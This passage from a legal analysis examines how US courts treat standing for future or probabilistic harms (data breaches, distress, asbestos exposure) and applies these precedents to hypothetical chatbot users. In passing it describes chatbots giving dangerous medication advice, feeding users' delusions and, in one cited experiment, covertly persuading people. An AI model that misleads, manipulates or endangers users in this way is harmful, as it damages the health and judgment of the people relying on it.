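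The appeals court in Atlanta reasoned similarly in *Florida State Conference of the NAACP v. Browning* (2008), where a civil rights group challenged a voter registration law. The court estimated that about 200 of the group's members would have to register under the law and that the state would reject 2% of minority applicants. On those figures, there was a 98% chance that the state would reject at least one member, although nobody could say which.

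### The resistance

Less than a year after the skin cancer decision, a different panel of D.C. Circuit judges made clear in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007) that they disliked it. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion, and he later wrote *TransUnion*. Congress had told the government to require a dashboard light that warns drivers about underinflated tires. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the resulting rule was too weak and would lead to several hundred extra crash injuries a year.

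Kavanaugh accepted that crash injuries are concrete and particularized, but objected that these were not imminent. Nobody could say which few hundred of 300 million Americans would have these accidents, or when. Combining the members' claims did not help, because in his view "130,000 remote and speculative claims" were no better than one. Almost every government decision slightly raises or lowers somebody's risk, so a more generous rule would let almost anyone challenge almost any regulation.

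The panel would have dismissed the case at once if it had only the Supreme Court's precedents to follow, but it was also bound by the skin cancer decision. Kavanaugh therefore set out a two-part test. The defendant's conduct must substantially increase the risk of harm, and the total risk, including that increase, must also be substantial. He added that judges should take "a very strict understanding" of "substantial", and asked Public Citizen for better evidence.

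The group's statistician estimated that one feature of the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of dying in a crash by between about 1 in 83,000 and 1 in 12,000. This risk of death was higher than the skin cancer risk, and would mean roughly two to eleven deaths among 130,000 members. The court nevertheless dismissed the case in a second decision of the same name, *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), because it did not trust the figures. The statistician had included tires that manufacturers had recalled, which often fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which Public Citizen's preferred standard would turn the light on sooner, but ignored the 39% in which it would turn the light on later.

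The judges did not say whether a sound estimate of the same size would have been enough. Their decision shows how closely a court may examine the numbers before it considers whether the defendant broke the law. OpenAI's counts of users in crisis would fail such an examination because they do not show which crises ChatGPT caused.

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected an argument based on large numbers. The Forest Service had stopped giving the public notice of certain small logging projects and a chance to comment or appeal. Environmental groups sued, and one of their members regularly visited a site where the Service planned such a project. After the parties settled the dispute over that site, the groups kept challenging the general rule. They argued that hundreds of thousands of their members used national forests across the country, so some would surely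 come across an affected project eventually.

Justice Breyer thought the statistical likelihood that some member would be injured was plainly enough. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, required a particular project that threatened a particular member. Bradley and Young accept that injury was mathematically almost certain, but they still defend the result because the statistics did not show who would be injured, or where, when or how, so the justices would have had no real situation to examine.

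It is unclear how much of the skin cancer decision survives *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*. Bradford Mank, a law professor, published an article on *Summers* in 2010, but acknowledged the next year that his view of what the case meant for the skin cancer decision had "changed somewhat" (Mank, 2011).

One way to reconcile the two cases is to ask whether the plaintiffs have been exposed to the danger at all. Everyone in NRDC lives under the same ozone layer, but many members of a hiking group will never go near an affected logging site. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, made a similar distinction in a case about antibacterial soap, in which NRDC wanted to make the government finish its rules on two chemicals. The court let NRDC sue over triclosan, which was potentially dangerous and which at least one member frequently encountered in soap, but not over triclocarban,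 because NRDC had no evidence that any member had direct contact with it. On this reading, someone who regularly uses a faulty chatbot is like the member exposed to triclosan, and a group that only assumes some of its members use one has a weaker case.

### Should severity count?

A court could consider how severe a future harm would be as well as how probable it is. The Second Circuit did so in *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), in which consumers challenged the government's failure to ban meat from livestock that might have mad cow disease. The court let them sue, reasoning that the graver a harm is, the less likely it needs to be. In the skin cancer case, NRDC went further and argued that any scientifically demonstrable increase in the threat of death or serious illness should be enough to sue. The D.C. Circuit noted that appeals courts disagreed on this point and avoided deciding it.

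Jonathan Nash, a law professor, proposes judging future harms by their expected value, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that identity theft costs its victim $150 on average and that a serious mental health crisis causes $1 million in harm. A one-in-three chance of the identity theft and a 1-in-20,000 chance of the crisis then have the same expected cost, $50. A judge who looks only at probability would take the identity theft far more seriously, but an insurer would charge the same to cover either risk. Severity matters especially when money cannot repair the damage, as when someone may die. If a plaintiff must wait until the harm is nearly certain, an injunction may come too late to prevent it.

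An expected-value test would exclude almost nothing. Nash would find an injury whenever the expected value is above zero, which is true of any real risk, however small. Andrew Hessick, another law professor, would likewise let every claim about a risk of future injury satisfy the Constitution. According to Bradley and Young, both would then give judges some discretion to turn away small risks, which brings back the question of how small is too small. Mank would let a person challenge a government action that adds a lifetime risk of at least one in a million of death or serious injury. That threshold is clear, but nothing in Article III supports one in a million over one in ten thousand. An expected-value test would also require judges to assign a monetary value to a psychotic episode, or at least rank it against other harms, before hearing any evidence about what the defendant did.

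Severity probably influences judges even when they do not say so. But neither *Clapper* nor *Murthy* contains a rule that lowers the required probability for severe harms, and a plaintiff in federal court cannot count on one.

### Describing the injury differently

Bradley and Young think this search for a threshold is a mistake, because the probability of an injury depends on how one describes it. Suppose a company wrongly discloses a woman's personal data. If her injury is identity theft, it may never happen. If it is the anxiety she feels now, or the money she has spent protecting herself, she has already suffered it. And if being wrongfully put at risk is itself an injury, she has had one since the disclosure.

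The same is true of Nadia, whose chatbot has not yet given her a dangerous answer. She is very unlikely to end up in the hospital, but if she pays for the chatbot and it is worth less than the company led her to believe, she has arguably already lost money. Courts have disagreed about similar claims over ordinary products. In 2011 one appeals court let buyers sue the maker of a toy that posed a risk to children, and in 2014 another dismissed a product suit because the danger might never occur.

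Bradley and Young would not let plaintiffs choose whichever description suits them. They would always count physical injury and financial loss, but never a citizen's general interest in seeing the law obeyed. For other harms, they would look to the law under which the plaintiff is suing. If a contract, a statute or the common law protects people against a certain kind of risk, a court should be more willing to treat exposure to that risk as an injury. Courts would consider whether the harm is too distant to deal with now under ripeness, the doctrine that lets a court postpone a dispute that is not ready for decision, or when deciding whether the plaintiff deserves an injunction.

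Kavanaugh had already rejected the boldest version of this argument, in which the risk itself is the injury, in the D.C. Circuit's 2007 decision. He reasoned that a mere increase in risk is abstract, and that it is not particularized because everyone in the population gets "the same dose of risk". He also reasoned that if lawyers could redescribe every possible harm as a present risk, the Supreme Court's distinction between imminent harms and merely possible ones would disappear.

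The point about equal doses is the weakest, because risks often differ from person to person. A chatbot that encourages delusions, for example, is more dangerous to someone with a history of psychosis. The last point is much harder to answer. Bradley and Young largely accept the consequence, since they would drop the separate imminence requirement, and they admit that parts of their proposal conflict with what the Supreme Court has said. *TransUnion* also held that risk alone cannot support damages. Their argument explains well why the cases look inconsistent, but a plaintiff who relied on it today would be asking a federal judge to change the law. It is more useful for drafting statutes and contracts that define the injury clearly.

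### One million users

Suppose that a fault in a chatbot gives each of its one million users a 1-in-20,000 chance, over the next year, of a serious mental health crisis that they would otherwise have avoided. The expected number of cases is 50. If the cases are independent, the actual number will usually be between 36 and 64, and the chance of no cases at all is about 2 in 10²².

One of these users asks a federal court to order the developer to fix the fault. She loses under *Clapper* because a harm with a 0.005% chance of happening is not "certainly impending". She very probably loses under *Driehaus* and *Murthy* too. The harm would come soon enough, but the court in *Beck* found a 33% probability insufficient, and that is 6,600 times hers.

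She would win under the skin cancer decision if it is still good law. Her risk is ten times the risk the court accepted, and she faces it over a year instead of a lifetime. An organization representing all million users could expect 50 members to suffer a crisis, compared with NRDC's two to four.

Her prospects under *Public Citizen* depend partly on how common such crises are without the chatbot. If one user in a hundred would have one, the fault raises the total risk from 1% to 1.005%, and a judge would hardly call that increase substantial. If such crises are otherwise almost unknown, the increase is proportionally large, but the total risk is still only about 1 in 20,000. That is within the range that Public Citizen's statistician claimed for fatal crashes, so the decision does not technically rule it out, but Kavanaugh's insistence on strictness suggests that she would lose. The organization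 would do no better by adding up a million remote claims, and under *Summers* it would also have to identify a member whom the fault threatens.

The academic tests lead to the opposite result. If each crisis causes $1 million in harm, the expected harm is $50 per user and $50 million in total, so Nash would find an injury. The risk is 50 times Mank's threshold, even without counting later years. If exposure to the risk is itself the injury, all one million users have already been injured.

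Some users may face a much higher risk than the average, which would make them much better plaintiffs. Suppose that 1,000 of the users have a history of psychosis and that half of the 50 expected crises will occur among them. Each of those 1,000 people has a 2.5% risk, which is 500 times the average. That is still far below the 33% in *Beck*, but one of them could sue by name, with medical records and an expert to explain why that person in particular is at risk.

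The developer would reply that this person can stop using the chatbot. The automakers argued similarly in *Public Citizen* that drivers could check their own tires, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument because a careful driver cannot make other drivers careful. That reasoning would help a relative or neighbor who might get hurt during a user's crisis and cannot control whether the user keeps chatting, but it would not help someone whose only danger comes from their own conversations. Even so, the relative or neighbor would have to predict what another person will do, which is the kind of guess that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*.

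## Is stolen data an injury before anyone misuses it?

Since at least 2007, American federal courts have been deciding whether people can sue over stolen personal data that nobody has yet misused. These decisions are the closest large body of precedent for harms from AI conversations. After a typical breach, the company knows whose records the hackers took, but nobody knows which of those people, who may number in the millions, will suffer identity theft or when. A suit over a chatbot that gave many users the same dangerous answer would look similar.

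Few victims of a breach can trace a financial loss to it. Meal's *Time for SCOTUS to Step In* explains why lawyers look instead for an injury that every victim shares. A class action, a single suit on behalf of many people, requires that the questions they share outweigh their individual ones. If lawyers sued only for those who had lost money, they would leave out nearly everyone, and the court would have to examine each person's losses separately.

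Victims usually claim four injuries: loss of control over private information, the risk that somebody will misuse it, money or time spent on precautions such as credit monitoring (a service that watches for fraud in a person's name), and anxiety. Courts have treated these claims very differently, and most of the early disagreement was about risk.

### How likely is misuse?

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, accepted that the risk of future fraud could count as an injury in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group* (2015). Hackers' malware had potentially exposed 350,000 credit cards used at the department store, and criminals had already used 9,200 of them. The judges found that customers faced a substantial risk of further fraud, and asked why else hackers would break into the store's database. They also took Neiman Marcus's offer of a year of free credit monitoring as a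 sign that the risk was real. The D.C. Circuit reached a similar result in *Attias v. CareFirst* (2017), after hackers took names and health insurance numbers. The law firm Mintz (2017) placed the Third and Sixth Circuits on the same side at the time, and the Second and Fourth on the other.

The Fourth Circuit had explained its view in Judge Albert Diaz's opinion in *Richard Beck v. Robert McDonald* (2017). In February 2013, a laptop with unencrypted records on about 7,400 patients disappeared from a veterans' hospital in South Carolina. The following year, the hospital discovered that four boxes of pathology reports on more than 2,000 patients were also missing. The patients who sued claimed that 33% of health-related data breaches lead to identity theft. Diaz answered that even if a third of these patients became victims, more than 66% would suffer no harm, so the figure "falls far short"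 of a substantial risk.

He also pointed out that the patients had to assume the thief wanted the data and not just the laptop, would pick out their records from thousands of others, and would succeed in using them. Even after the two sides in the laptop case had exchanged evidence, nobody had found a sign that the thief had opened the files. In Diaz's view, the threat became more speculative with each year that passed without misuse. He refused to treat the hospital's offer of free credit monitoring as an admission of danger, because that would discourage organizations from helping victims.

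The courts seem to have cared more about evidence of what the particular thieves were after than about the size of the risk. Criminals had used about 2.6% of the Neiman Marcus cards, and those customers could sue, while the patients could not sue even on the assumption that a third of them would become victims. The 2.6% counts only the fraud up to that point, but that fraud came from the breach in question and showed that these thieves wanted card numbers and were using them. The patients had a statistic about breaches in general and no evidence about their own thief.

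The Second Circuit turned this into a test in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Assocs., LLC* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Richard Sullivan. An employee of a company that provides mental health services to veterans had accidentally emailed about 65 colleagues a spreadsheet containing the Social Security numbers and other details of about 130 current and former staff. The two sides agreed to settle, but the trial judge asked on his own initiative whether anyone had standing, decided nobody did, and refused to approve the settlement.

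Sullivan told courts to consider whether somebody deliberately targeted the data, whether anyone has misused any of it, including data belonging to other victims of the same breach, and how sensitive it is. Social Security numbers are more dangerous to lose than credit card numbers, because the owner of a card can cancel it. No single factor is decisive. The employee who appealed lost, and her case was weak on the first two factors because a colleague had sent the file by mistake and she did not claim that anyone had misused it.

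Sullivan thought the appeals courts disagreed less than people said, because none had ruled out standing based on a risk of identity theft. His factors explain why the Neiman Marcus customers won and the hospital patients lost, but not why the court in *Beck* found that a one-in-three chance fell far short of the standard. If it does, few victims will ever meet that standard, however sophisticated the hackers were.

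### Paying for precautions

Many victims spend money or time protecting themselves, and they have argued that this is itself an injury. Diaz rejected the argument and called these losses "self-imposed harms." He relied on the Supreme Court's rule in *Clapper* that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a speculative threat.

The Eleventh Circuit applied the same rule in *Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant Partners* (2021), where a restaurant customer cancelled his cards after hackers gained access to customers' card details. Crowell & Moring's *11th Cir. Rejects Standing Due to Threat of Future Identity Theft* (2021) recounts that he claimed for lost reward points, the time he spent, and being without his preferred cards. The judges held that these losses did not count as injury because he had inflicted them on himself. They also reasoned that cancelling the cards had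 made future fraud too speculative to count.

*TransUnion*, decided shortly after these cases, made precautions much more important. A person exposed to a risk now needs a separate concrete harm to seek damages, and time and money spent on precautions are an obvious candidate. According to WilmerHale's *Year in Review* (2024), the First and Second Circuits accepted them as concrete harm in 2023, as the Third had in 2022, provided that the risk of identity theft is imminent.

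In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit allowed either the cost of precautions or emotional distress to serve as the separate harm. The First Circuit followed in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), counting the time patients lost after hackers took their records from a pharmacy. These courts avoid the problem of self-inflicted injury by first asking whether the risk is substantial. Someone who buys credit monitoring after a trivial leak still has no standing. But if the risk is substantial, a victim who spent an afternoon on the phone to the bank may have a better claim than one who did nothing.

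Nancy Bohnak left her job at an insurance agency in about 2014. In April 2021, somebody broke into the agency's systems and obtained her name and Social Security number, which the firm still held unencrypted. The trial judge found that she had standing to sue but dismissed her claim because she could only speculate about her losses. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan Companies, Inc.* (2023), the Second Circuit reversed the dismissal and let her seek damages. It used *TransUnion* to decide whether her injury was concrete and the *McMorris* factors to decide whether it was imminent, and it held that an injury sufficient for standing also satisfied the requirement to plead damages.

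*Clemens*, *Webb* and *Bohnak* all apply *TransUnion* and remain good law in their circuits. *Remijas* and *Attias* no longer support damages for risk alone, although their reasoning about when misuse is imminent survives. The Seventh Circuit now describes *Remijas* as a case about money customers had to spend on credit monitoring. *McMorris* still governs imminence in the Second Circuit. *Beck* still binds the Fourth Circuit, and it applied in a 2025 case involving nearly 3 million drivers.

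### *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance*

Elephant sells car and home insurance. To save customers time, its website filled in their driver's license numbers after they typed in details such as a name, address and date of birth. Between March 26 and April 1, 2022, hackers broke into Elephant's network and took the license numbers of nearly 3 million people. The plaintiffs believe the hackers typed strangers' details into the website and collected the numbers it supplied.

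Trinity Bias, Jaime Cardenas, Christopher Holmes and Robert Shaw sued on behalf of everyone affected. All four had spent time checking their financial records, and Holmes and Shaw also reported fear, anxiety and stress. Cardenas and Holmes had found their license numbers on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data. Holmes was also receiving more spam calls, but he could not trace them to Elephant because the hackers had not taken phone numbers. A trial judge dismissed the whole case for lack of standing.

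The Fourth Circuit revived part of the suit in Judge Julius Richardson's opinion in *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025). Cardenas and Holmes could seek damages because their numbers were on the dark web, but Bias and Shaw could not.

Richardson began with the loss of control over the data. He compared it to the public disclosure of private information, a traditional legal wrong. Elephant objected that it had disclosed nothing, since the hackers had posted the numbers. Richardson replied that *TransUnion* requires a resemblance between harms, and that the other elements of the old wrong matter only if they help to define the harm. He gave the example of a person trapped in a storage closet for a day. False imprisonment usually requires an intent to confine, but the person loses the day whether or not anyone intended it. Similarly, Elephant's role in the disclosure might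 determine whether it was liable, but it did not change the harm to Cardenas and Holmes.

Publicity was different, because Richardson thought it was part of the harm itself. Telling a few people a secret does not have the same effect as telling the public. As far as anyone knew, only the hackers had Bias's and Shaw's numbers, so the two were in the same position as the 6,332 people in *TransUnion* whose false terrorist alerts never left the company. Cardenas's number was available only to buyers, but Richardson still considered it public, since newspapers also cost money.

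All four then failed on the risk of future misuse. Richardson read *Beck* as setting a minimum risk of 33% in data-breach cases, and "presumably a good bit higher." Cardenas and Holmes were closer to fraud than the other two, but a criminal would still have to obtain one of their numbers, combine it with enough other information to impersonate them, and do so before the number changed. Richardson put no figures on these steps. Even if each had a two-in-three chance of following the one before, the chance of all three would be about 30%, which is below the 33% minimum.

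Richardson acknowledged that other appeals courts had found an imminent injury in similar circumstances, but he criticized them for not working through the steps. He thought many of them were in effect accepting a reasonable probability of harm, a standard the Supreme Court had rejected in *Clapper*. His criticism has some force, because asking why else hackers would steal data establishes their motive but gives little indication of how many of 3 million people they will manage to defraud.

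The plaintiffs also wanted an order requiring Elephant to improve its security, because it might suffer another breach. Richardson compared them to the man in *Lyons*, who could not seek an injunction even though the police had choked him. Nothing suggested that hackers would target Elephant again, or that a second breach would involve the four plaintiffs' data.

That left the time they had spent and their distress. Richardson assumed that both could be concrete injuries but held that they count only when they are a response to a separate, imminent harm. Otherwise people could create standing by spending time instead of money, or by saying that they were upset, which a defendant can rarely disprove. Holmes and Shaw both reported anxiety about the same hack. Holmes has standing for another reason, so a court could include his anxiety in his damages, but Shaw has no other basis for standing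 and can recover nothing.

A footnote in the opinion is more encouraging for people who face a small risk of severe harm. Richardson wrote that *Beck*'s floor might apply only to data breaches and similar injuries involving information. He added that "substantial risk" might depend on expected value and not just probability, citing a 1996 decision in which the D.C. Circuit considered severity. But he took no position on either point.

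### The conflict with *Baysal*

The Seventh Circuit had decided an almost identical case the other way in *Alp Baysal v. Midvale Indemnity Company* (2023). There too, an insurer's website filled in driver's license numbers for anyone who typed in a stranger's name and address. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion, held that a license number is neither embarrassing, like a poor credit score, nor private, like medical details. Drivers show their licenses to hotels, banks and car rental companies all the time. He found no state that had ever allowed people to sue over the disclosure of a license number.

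Easterbrook was equally unsympathetic to the plaintiffs' worry and to the credit monitoring one of them had bought. Nobody had explained how a thief could obtain credit with a license number, so the monitoring guarded against something the leak had not made more likely. He compared the plaintiff to someone who is sad about the leak and eats a chocolate bar to cheer up. The chocolate costs money, but its price is not an injury from the leak. Judge Kenneth Ripple dissented, arguing that Congress had passed a law to protect drivers' records because their disclosure could lead to stalking, fraud and violence.

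Richardson answered that Social Security numbers are not embarrassing either, yet Easterbrook seemed to accept that publishing them would be an injury. This is a good reply to Easterbrook's point about embarrassment, but a weaker one to his point that people hand over their license numbers freely. *The Question of Standing in Leaks of Non-'Salacious' Data* (Loewenson, 2025) reports that in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had reached a conclusion similar to Easterbrook's.

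Meal criticizes *Holmes* from the companies' side. He argues that the dark web is not public, because buyers need special software, must find the right market by word of mouth and have to commit a crime. He also notices a tension in Richardson's opinion, which said in discussing future fraud that nobody could assume a criminal would acquire any particular number, but treated the same listing as a release to the public in discussing publicity. These statements can be reconciled, because a newspaper publishes a secret even if few people read that page. But the harm from a listing that nobody may ever open looks slight. Meal would also raise the minimum risk from 33% to 50%, because the Supreme Court has said a future injury must be "likely."

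In McCarron's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Elephant asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict. It asked whether the defendant, and not a third party, must commit the act that resembles the traditional wrong, and whether publishing information that is neither embarrassing nor sensitive can be an injury. The justices decided neither question. Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reported in late May that the parties had settled and the Court had granted their joint request to dismiss the petition. The Fourth Circuit's decision therefore stands, as does the Seventh's.

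Lower courts continue to look for evidence of misuse. On April 23, 2026, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a suit by a user of Bitcoin Depot's cryptocurrency machines because he had not described any specific misuse of his data (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026, *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue*). The law firm Orrick (2026) says the Eleventh Circuit typically requires such evidence, and gives data for sale on a dark web marketplace as an example. A listing can therefore help a victim in both the Eleventh Circuit, which treats it as evidence of misuse, and the Fourth Circuit, which treats it as the injury itself.

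### Applying the precedents to chatbots

Courts have inferred much of the danger in data breaches from the thief's motive. A chatbot case usually has no thief, which weakens the user's claim about risk. Nobody behind the faulty chatbot wanted Ruth to take two medicines that would make her bleed. A user could point to a similar motive only if somebody had built the chatbot to mislead people, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment on covert persuasion.

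The harm is also easier to connect to the defendant when there is no thief. Elephant could say that criminals had posted the license numbers, and the plaintiffs had to predict what other criminals would do with them. A chatbot's developer cannot blame a hacker for an answer that its own model produced. It is still uncertain whether the user will follow the answer and whether it will hurt them.

The faulty answer is the closest equivalent of the stolen record. Ruth and Owen both received one. Nadia did not, so she resembles a customer of a company that has poor security but has not been hacked. Her position is weaker than that of the plaintiffs in *Holmes*, who could not get an injunction against a second breach even though the first had already happened.

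A stolen Social Security number can remain useful to criminals for years. Bad advice about medicines usually stops being dangerous once the user learns it is wrong, much as a stolen card number becomes useless once its owner cancels the card. A distorted belief or growing dependence on a chatbot may last longer, but the user would have to prove that it exists and that the chatbot caused it, whereas a breach victim often receives a letter confirming that hackers took the data.

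The dark-web listing has no single equivalent in chatbot cases. As evidence that misuse has begun, it resembles proof that the same fault has already hurt other users. The *McMorris* factors would allow a court to consider such proof, but it may show that the risk is small. Criminals had used about one in 38 of the Neiman Marcus cards. If a chatbot's fault puts one user in 100,000 in hospital, the risk is some 2,600 times lower, even if every victim is counted.

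In *Holmes*, the listing was also an injury in itself because it made private information public. A conversation with a chatbot is normally private, so a user who receives a harmful answer does not suffer a similar injury. If a developer leaked the conversations, the case would be an ordinary data breach. The victims might have a stronger case than Elephant's customers, since many people tell chatbots about their health, and Easterbrook gave medical details as an example of private information.

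The rulings on precautions and distress are easier to apply. Suppose Owen reads about the error and pays a doctor to check whether the pills damaged his kidneys. Under *Clemens* and *Webb*, the bill could support a claim for damages if he faced a substantial risk of kidney damage. Under *Beck*, it would be a self-imposed cost unless that risk was well above 33%. If he claims only for his panic attacks, his position is much like Shaw's. The danger of bleeding had passed before Owen knew about it, so his distress was not a response to an imminent harm.

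The comparison is least reliable when the possible harm is severe. In a footnote to *Beck*, Diaz explained that courts are more generous in environmental cases because money often cannot repair the damage, as when a species dies out. By contrast, he wrote, money can usually restore data breach victims to their original position. Money cannot restore someone who has died by suicide, and it may not restore someone who has had a psychotic episode. A chatbot user in Virginia could therefore argue that the 33% floor does not apply to such risks. Richardson's footnote only leaves that argument open.

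## Can distress or exposure count as injury before illness appears?

In data-breach cases, distress usually accompanies some other harm, such as a risk of identity theft. A person frightened by a chatbot may have suffered no other harm. Someone who has spent months talking to a chatbot that feeds delusions, but has so far stayed well, can point only to the exposure. Courts have dealt with both problems in cases about debt collectors and asbestos.

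### Worry and fear

In a footnote in *TransUnion*, Kavanaugh wrote that someone who knows about a risk might suffer emotional harm from it now, but the U.S. Supreme Court took "no position on whether or how" that harm could support standing. He mentioned one possible historical analogue, intentional infliction of emotional distress, which is a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue).

Intentional infliction of emotional distress is hard to prove. The defendant must have behaved outrageously and either meant to cause severe distress or recklessly ignored the risk of causing it. A developer that carelessly released a faulty model would seldom meet this standard. Elangovan (2024), a lawyer, argues that lower courts have ignored this problem by accepting distress plus a risk of future harm without finding a matching traditional wrong. Richardson's approach in *Holmes* compares harms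 rather than every element of the traditional wrong, so the developer's intentions would not matter. The severity of the distress probably would, because severe distress is the harm this tort addresses.

The strictest answer since *TransUnion* is the Seventh Circuit's *Pierre v. Midland Credit Management, Inc.* (2022). Renetrice Pierre had defaulted on a credit card, and in 2015 a collection company sent her a letter offering a discount if she paid. The debt was by then too old to sue over, and the company promised in the letter that it would not sue. But under Illinois law, a payment or even a promise to pay could make the debt enforceable again. The letter left Pierre confused and afraid of another lawsuit. She phoned the company, then found a lawyer and sued under the federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act.

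The trial judge ruled that the letter was illegal, and a jury awarded Pierre's class about $350,000. The appeals court threw out the award by two votes to one. Pierre had not paid or promised anything, and Chief Judge Diane Sykes wrote that "worry, like confusion, is insufficient to confer standing in this context."

Judge David Hamilton dissented. Congress had passed the Act partly because abusive collectors were contributing to marital instability, and the Act forbids threats, obscene language and harassing calls, which are most likely to cause distress. Hamilton's argument is stronger, because the majority's rule leaves many victims of those practices unable to sue in federal court. A later opinion in the same case, *Renetrice Pierre v. Midland Credit Management* (2022), criticized the majority for "painting with too broad a brush." But *Article III Standing* (2023) records that the full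 court refused to rehear the case and the Supreme Court declined to review it. The following year, according to the legal news site JD Supra, the Seventh Circuit turned away a bankrupt man who said that a collector's letters had "confused," "scared," and "alarmed" him.

Federal appeals courts disagree about when distress is enough to sue. Hannah Hekel received a letter demanding over $8,000 and said she lost money and sleep because of it. The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, held that she lacked standing. Her lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and their *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Zimmer, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes how other appeals courts have ruled. According to the brief, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, let two people sue over fear and anxiety caused by intimidating letters. The brief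 also reports that the Third Circuit accepts emotional harm but not confusion alone. The Eleventh accepts stress and lost sleep if the person also spent time dealing with the problem, and the Sixth has said that extreme distress can be enough but ordinary anxiety is not.

These lawyers had an interest in making the disagreement look sharp. Hekel may have lost partly because she lacked proof. The law firm McGlinchey's *No Standing for FDCPA Claims Due to Lack of Injury* reports that she filed copies of her lease and the letter, but no receipts, doctor's notes or sworn statements about her injuries. Zimmer and colleagues also cited a 2017 decision to place the Fourth Circuit on their side. A month after they filed the brief, Richardson held in *Holmes* that distress can support a claim for damages only if it responds to a separate, imminent harm. That case concerned fear of later fraud. Read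 literally, the rule would also bar a claim for damages by someone a chatbot terrified directly, but Richardson may not have intended that.

There is more agreement that confusion alone is not an injury. The trade publication insideARM explains that in a 2022 case, the Fifth Circuit rejected a comparison with fraudulent misrepresentation because that tort compensates people for losing money. A user who believed a chatbot's false answer for a week without acting on it has much the same complaint.

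Some trial judges look for physical signs of distress. In *Kurtis v. Equifax Information Services* (2025), the plaintiff wanted her case sent back to an Indiana state court, so the defendant had to argue that she had suffered a real injury. The federal judge found no "physical manifestations" of her distress and returned the case to the state court. A chatbot user with records of insomnia, weight loss or panic attacks would therefore have a stronger case for injury than one who says only that the conversation was upsetting.

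Distress about somebody else's treatment is an even weaker basis for a claim. Bayefsky (2016) describes a 1995 case in which a zoo visitor reported sleeplessness, depression and anger over the possible transfer of an elephant. The D.C. Circuit held that such general emotional harm was not an injury, however deeply felt. In June 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) dismissed a Florida lawyer's claim over the embarrassment, distress and lost time he experienced representing a client against a debt collector. Someone who sued over the distress of reading a stranger's disturbing chatbot transcript in a newspaper would very likely lose for the same reason.

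### Why tort law is wary of distress

A person with standing still needs a cause of action. Most claims against chatbot developers allege carelessness, and American courts have long restricted claims for distress caused by carelessness. The Supreme Court explained the main approaches in *Consolidated Rail Corp. v. Gottshall* (1994), a suit by a railroad worker who had watched a friend die of a heart attack while their crew worked in extreme heat. At the time, some states required a physical impact on the plaintiff. Others allowed claims from anyone in the "zone of danger," where the defendant's carelessness had put them at immediate risk of physical harm. Many also let close relatives sue if they had seen the accident. The Court adopted the zone-of-danger test for railroad workers suing under federal law.

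Courts set these limits because distress is easy to claim and hard to disprove, and because a careless act can upset far more people than it physically injures, so a company could face liability out of proportion to its fault. Richardson relied on the same history in *Holmes*, explaining that tort law traditionally treated distress as "parasitic" damages, which a plaintiff could recover only by attaching them to another injury. Someone who breaks a leg in a crash can also claim for nightmares about it, but someone who has only the nightmares may get nothing.

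Courts have made exceptions for distress claims against telegraph companies that wrongly reported a death and undertakers who mishandled a body, because carelessness in those businesses is especially likely to cause serious distress. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2012), published by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, would allow claims for serious emotional harm arising from other activities and relationships that carry the same risk. This rule could plausibly cover a company that sells a chatbot as a companion or counselor, but is much less likely to cover one that sells a coding assistant.

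Owen, whose panic attacks began a month after he took the pills, would have trouble meeting the ordinary tests. He was at immediate risk of physical harm for a while, but many courts would ask whether he feared for his safety during that time, and he did not know he was in danger.

### Asbestos without illness

Michael Buckley removed insulation from pipes for Metro-North, a commuter railroad in New York. From 1985 to 1988 the job exposed him to asbestos for about an hour each working day, and the dust often covered him. After attending a class on asbestos in 1987, he began to fear that he would get cancer. His regular checkups found no disease. One of his two experts estimated his added risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos-related disease at 1% to 5%, and the other estimated it at 1% to 3%.

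In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected Buckley's claims for compensation for his fear and for the cost of future checkups. He had sued under a federal statute that makes railroads liable for negligently injuring their workers.

Buckley had argued that the asbestos dust was a physical impact, which would have satisfied the test in *Gottshall*. Justice Breyer answered that the test does not count contact with a substance that might cause disease much later. Contact with carcinogens is very common, and he cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had encountered asbestos at work. If each could sue over fear of disease, juries would have to separate serious fears from trivial ones, and nobody could predict the cost. Breyer's argument applies at least as strongly to chatbots, which about half of American adults use.

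The Court was somewhat more sympathetic to the claim for checkups. Breyer accepted that exposure can create a real need for tests, but he would not allow workers without symptoms to recover a lump sum for them. He thought it would be hard to separate the extra tests from those a doctor would recommend anyway. He also noted that many people already had another way to pay for tests, and that tens of millions might have a claim. Justices Ginsburg and Stevens disagreed with the majority on this point. Breyer left open more limited remedies, such as a fund that pays for tests as people have them.

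Six years later, in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), six former railroad workers did recover for fear of cancer. They had asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos. An expert testified that about 10% of people with asbestosis had died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the men could include this fear in their damages for pain and suffering if they proved it was "genuine and serious." They did not have to show that cancer was likely.

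Unlike Buckley, these men already had a disease. A worker with asbestosis and a modest risk of cancer can recover for fear of cancer, but a healthy worker with the same risk cannot. Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that paying for fear would leave less money for workers who later developed cancer. That concern is serious when a defendant may run out of money, as many asbestos companies did.

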